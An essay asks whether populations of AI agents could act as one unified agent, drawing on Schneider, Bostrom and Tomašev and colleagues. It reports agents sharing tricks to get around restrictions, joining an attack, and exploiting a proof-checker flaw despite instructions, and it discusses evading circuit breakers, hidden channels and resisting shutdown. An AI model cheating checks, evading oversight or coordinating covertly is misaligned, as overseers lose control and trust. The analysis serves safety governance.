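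Schneider does not claim that a global brain would be conscious or self-aware, and it would not need its own goals. She calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organisation controls it, and agential if it sets and pursues its own goals. A leashed global brain could be very powerful, but we would predict its behaviour by studying the company or government that controlled it. Her argument could therefore be sound even if there were no planetary mind.

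Schneider also worries about what she calls the megasystem control problem. Rival companies each test their own services, but those services could interact to form a larger system that behaves in ways none of the companies intended and that no company or government has authority over. The boundaries of such a system would be hard to identify, since a single app can belong to several networks at once. She adds that governments may run systems in secret. These warnings are reasonable, but they make her second premise difficult to test. If we look for a global brain and don't find one, it may be hidden, or we may have drawn its boundary in the wrong place.

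### What groups of agents have done

The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They also reported that about 700 of the agents had joined a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, Ananthaswamy (2026) asks whether the agents' interactions let them do something that each was unlikely to manage alone, and leaves the question open.

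Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, dates another incident to mid-June. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used an obscure German wiki as a shared memory, where they pooled answers and tricks for getting around their restrictions.

DeepMind researchers studied a smaller group of agents that could communicate. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reports that they gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems, a public forum, a shared library and a channel for complaints, and told them not to cheat. The agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. News of it spread through the library, and over the next 27 minutes, supposed solutions to the remaining problems began to appear.

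Nine per cent of the agents exploited the flaw deliberately. Another 5 per cent held back at first but joined in after others pulled ahead. Another 24 per cent refused, and some of them reported the cheats. The other 62 per cent never noticed a way to cheat. *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* in The Indian Express reports that the objectors checked fraudulent proofs, warned other agents, organised boycotts and suggested repairs to the checking program, all without human help.

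Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the group had suddenly become much better at mathematics. Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to watch for this kind of jump, so an alarm might have gone off, but for the wrong reason. The episode also shows why Bostrom's condition about checking the parts matters, since a collective that divides a problem into parts can be no more reliable than its method of checking them.

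The agents ended up in opposing camps, although Tomašev and colleagues suggest that copies of one model may have fewer conflicting aims than a group of people. All 100 agents had received the same warning against cheating, and Infobae describes the cheating agents as running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents also did not share all their knowledge, since most of them missed the flaw even though news of it was spreading through a library they could all use. This was only one experiment, but it makes it harder to assume that a shared memory will turn many agents into one.

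Agents with no common task may influence one another even less. On Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, AI agents post and comment, and people are only supposed to watch. In "Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?" (2026), Ming Li and colleagues found that the average content of the site's posts soon stabilized, but individual agents kept their own ways of writing and hardly adapted to the agents they exchanged comments with. No agent stayed influential for long, and the site did not develop a shared memory for later discussions to build on.

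Moltbook is an imperfect sample of what agents do by themselves. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, and that people could post while pretending to be agents. Still, the agents on Moltbook had very little influence on one another despite a great deal of contact. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, a common task gave the agents a reason to read what others had found, and one discovery changed the behaviour of part of the group in under half an hour.

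### Why it matters whether a collective is one agent

Suppose a company's thousand purchasing agents begin to buy far more computing time than anyone asked for. They may be acting as one agent with a stable goal that requires the computing time. Or they may have no common goal, and each may be buying because it sees the others buying and expects a shortage, as shoppers do before a storm.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the agents share a goal and the company blocks their purchases, we should expect them to look for computing time elsewhere, perhaps secretly, and to resist being switched off. If they are only reacting to one another, they should stop buying once each has a guaranteed supply.

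A remedy for one situation would also fail in the other. Guaranteeing the supply of computing time would not stop a collective that wanted it for some further purpose. If there was no common purpose, investigators would waste their time searching for one, and replacing all thousand agents without changing the purchasing rules would probably lead to another panic.

Removing the 50 most active agents might help the company find out which situation it was in, but only if it interpreted the result carefully. The remaining agents might buy more to make up the difference. We would expect that of a single agent whose parts had been damaged, but bakeries with no shared plan also sell more bread when a competitor closes. Evidence of a common goal would have to include agents giving up something they needed for their own tasks to keep the wider pattern going.

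Most of the safeguards that Tomašev and colleagues propose are meant for a market. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and leave a record of its actions that nobody could alter. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity rose too fast. Agents would also pay for the trouble they cause others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with 95 per cent redundant text would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate.

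Tomašev and colleagues think a system like this might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because what agents send one another is easier to monitor than the reasoning inside one model. This is plausible unless the agents share a goal that the safeguards obstruct, in which case they can divide a forbidden activity into pieces that each stay within the limits. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, and they warn that a powerful collective might take over the institutions that enforce the rules. Their safeguards are therefore weakest against a collective that has become a single agent.

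A population may also give people more time to learn. Schneider explains that many writers fear humanity would have only one chance to align a single superintelligence with human values. If one part of a population fails, overseers may be able to correct the others before they fail too, unless the failure spreads faster than people can respond.

Whether a system is unified also affects who should answer for any harm it causes. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which holds a firm liable as one entity. In a loose population, as on the internet, the owners of the agents and the people who set the rules would have to answer instead. Neely argues that a named person should own the whole system, not just the model inside it. A company can follow this advice for its own agents, but nobody can for Schneider's megasystems, because they span multiple companies.

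### Would better links make the agents one?

Bostrom thinks a collective could become a unified intellect if its members became increasingly integrated. Ananthaswamy describes a result that seems to support him. Researchers from Canada and Germany showed that a group of simple agents, such as bees, interacting by simple rules can be mathematically equivalent to one larger agent learning in many environments at once.

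A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. A swarm of bees has to choose between two nest sites, and half of its scouts start by favouring each one. Site A has a quality of 0.8 and site B a quality of 0.4. Each scout advertises her site for a time proportional to its quality, and in the next round every scout copies an advertisement she happens to meet. If a is the share of scouts that favour site A, the share in the next round is:

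0.8a / (0.8a + 0.4(1 − a))

Support for site A rises from 50 to 67, 80 and then 89 per cent in three rounds. The swarm behaves like a single learner that tries both sites and increasingly chooses the better one, although no scout has compared the two.

The example works because all the bees judge the sites by the same standard. Suppose instead that half of the scouts advertise A twice as strongly as B, and the other half advertise B twice as strongly as A. If support starts evenly split, neither site gains any. If the scouts copied one another more often, a swarm with a shared standard would decide sooner, but this one would stay as divided as before. The equivalence also applies only to a choice between fixed options. A collective that had to decide which options to consider, or what to do about an earlier bad choice, would need more than a rule for copying.

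Evidence from AI agents suggests that connections alone do not give a collective stable goals. In the mathematics experiment, the same channels carried both the cheating and the resistance to it, so better communication strengthened two opposing groups instead of merging them. On Moltbook, the agents had many connections but hardly influenced one another.

Schneider adds that when parts combine into a more organised whole, they lose some of their freedom, as cells do in a body. Linked agents would therefore be more likely to become a single agent if they had a common objective and a way to overrule members who disagreed, like the procedures that give a committee its own view. A company that owns a thousand agents can give them all one objective, appoint a coordinator and delete any agent that doesn't comply. Agents on the open internet serve rival owners, and no one can impose a common objective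 on them. If a unified collective appears, we should expect it first inside one company's fleet of agents, not across the whole network.

The Indian Express reports that the DeepMind researchers advise overseers against simply cutting the links between agents, because agents without a legitimate channel may create a hidden one. They recommend channels that agents find attractive and people can monitor, and rules that let a swarm govern itself, such as penalties that increase with each offence and procedures for making collective decisions. Such rules might have helped the agents that objected to the cheating. But a loose population also needs penalties and collective decisions to settle on common goals and hold its members to them. A swarm that learned to govern itself well could therefore become more like a single agent, and safeguards designed for a market would then be less effective against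 it.
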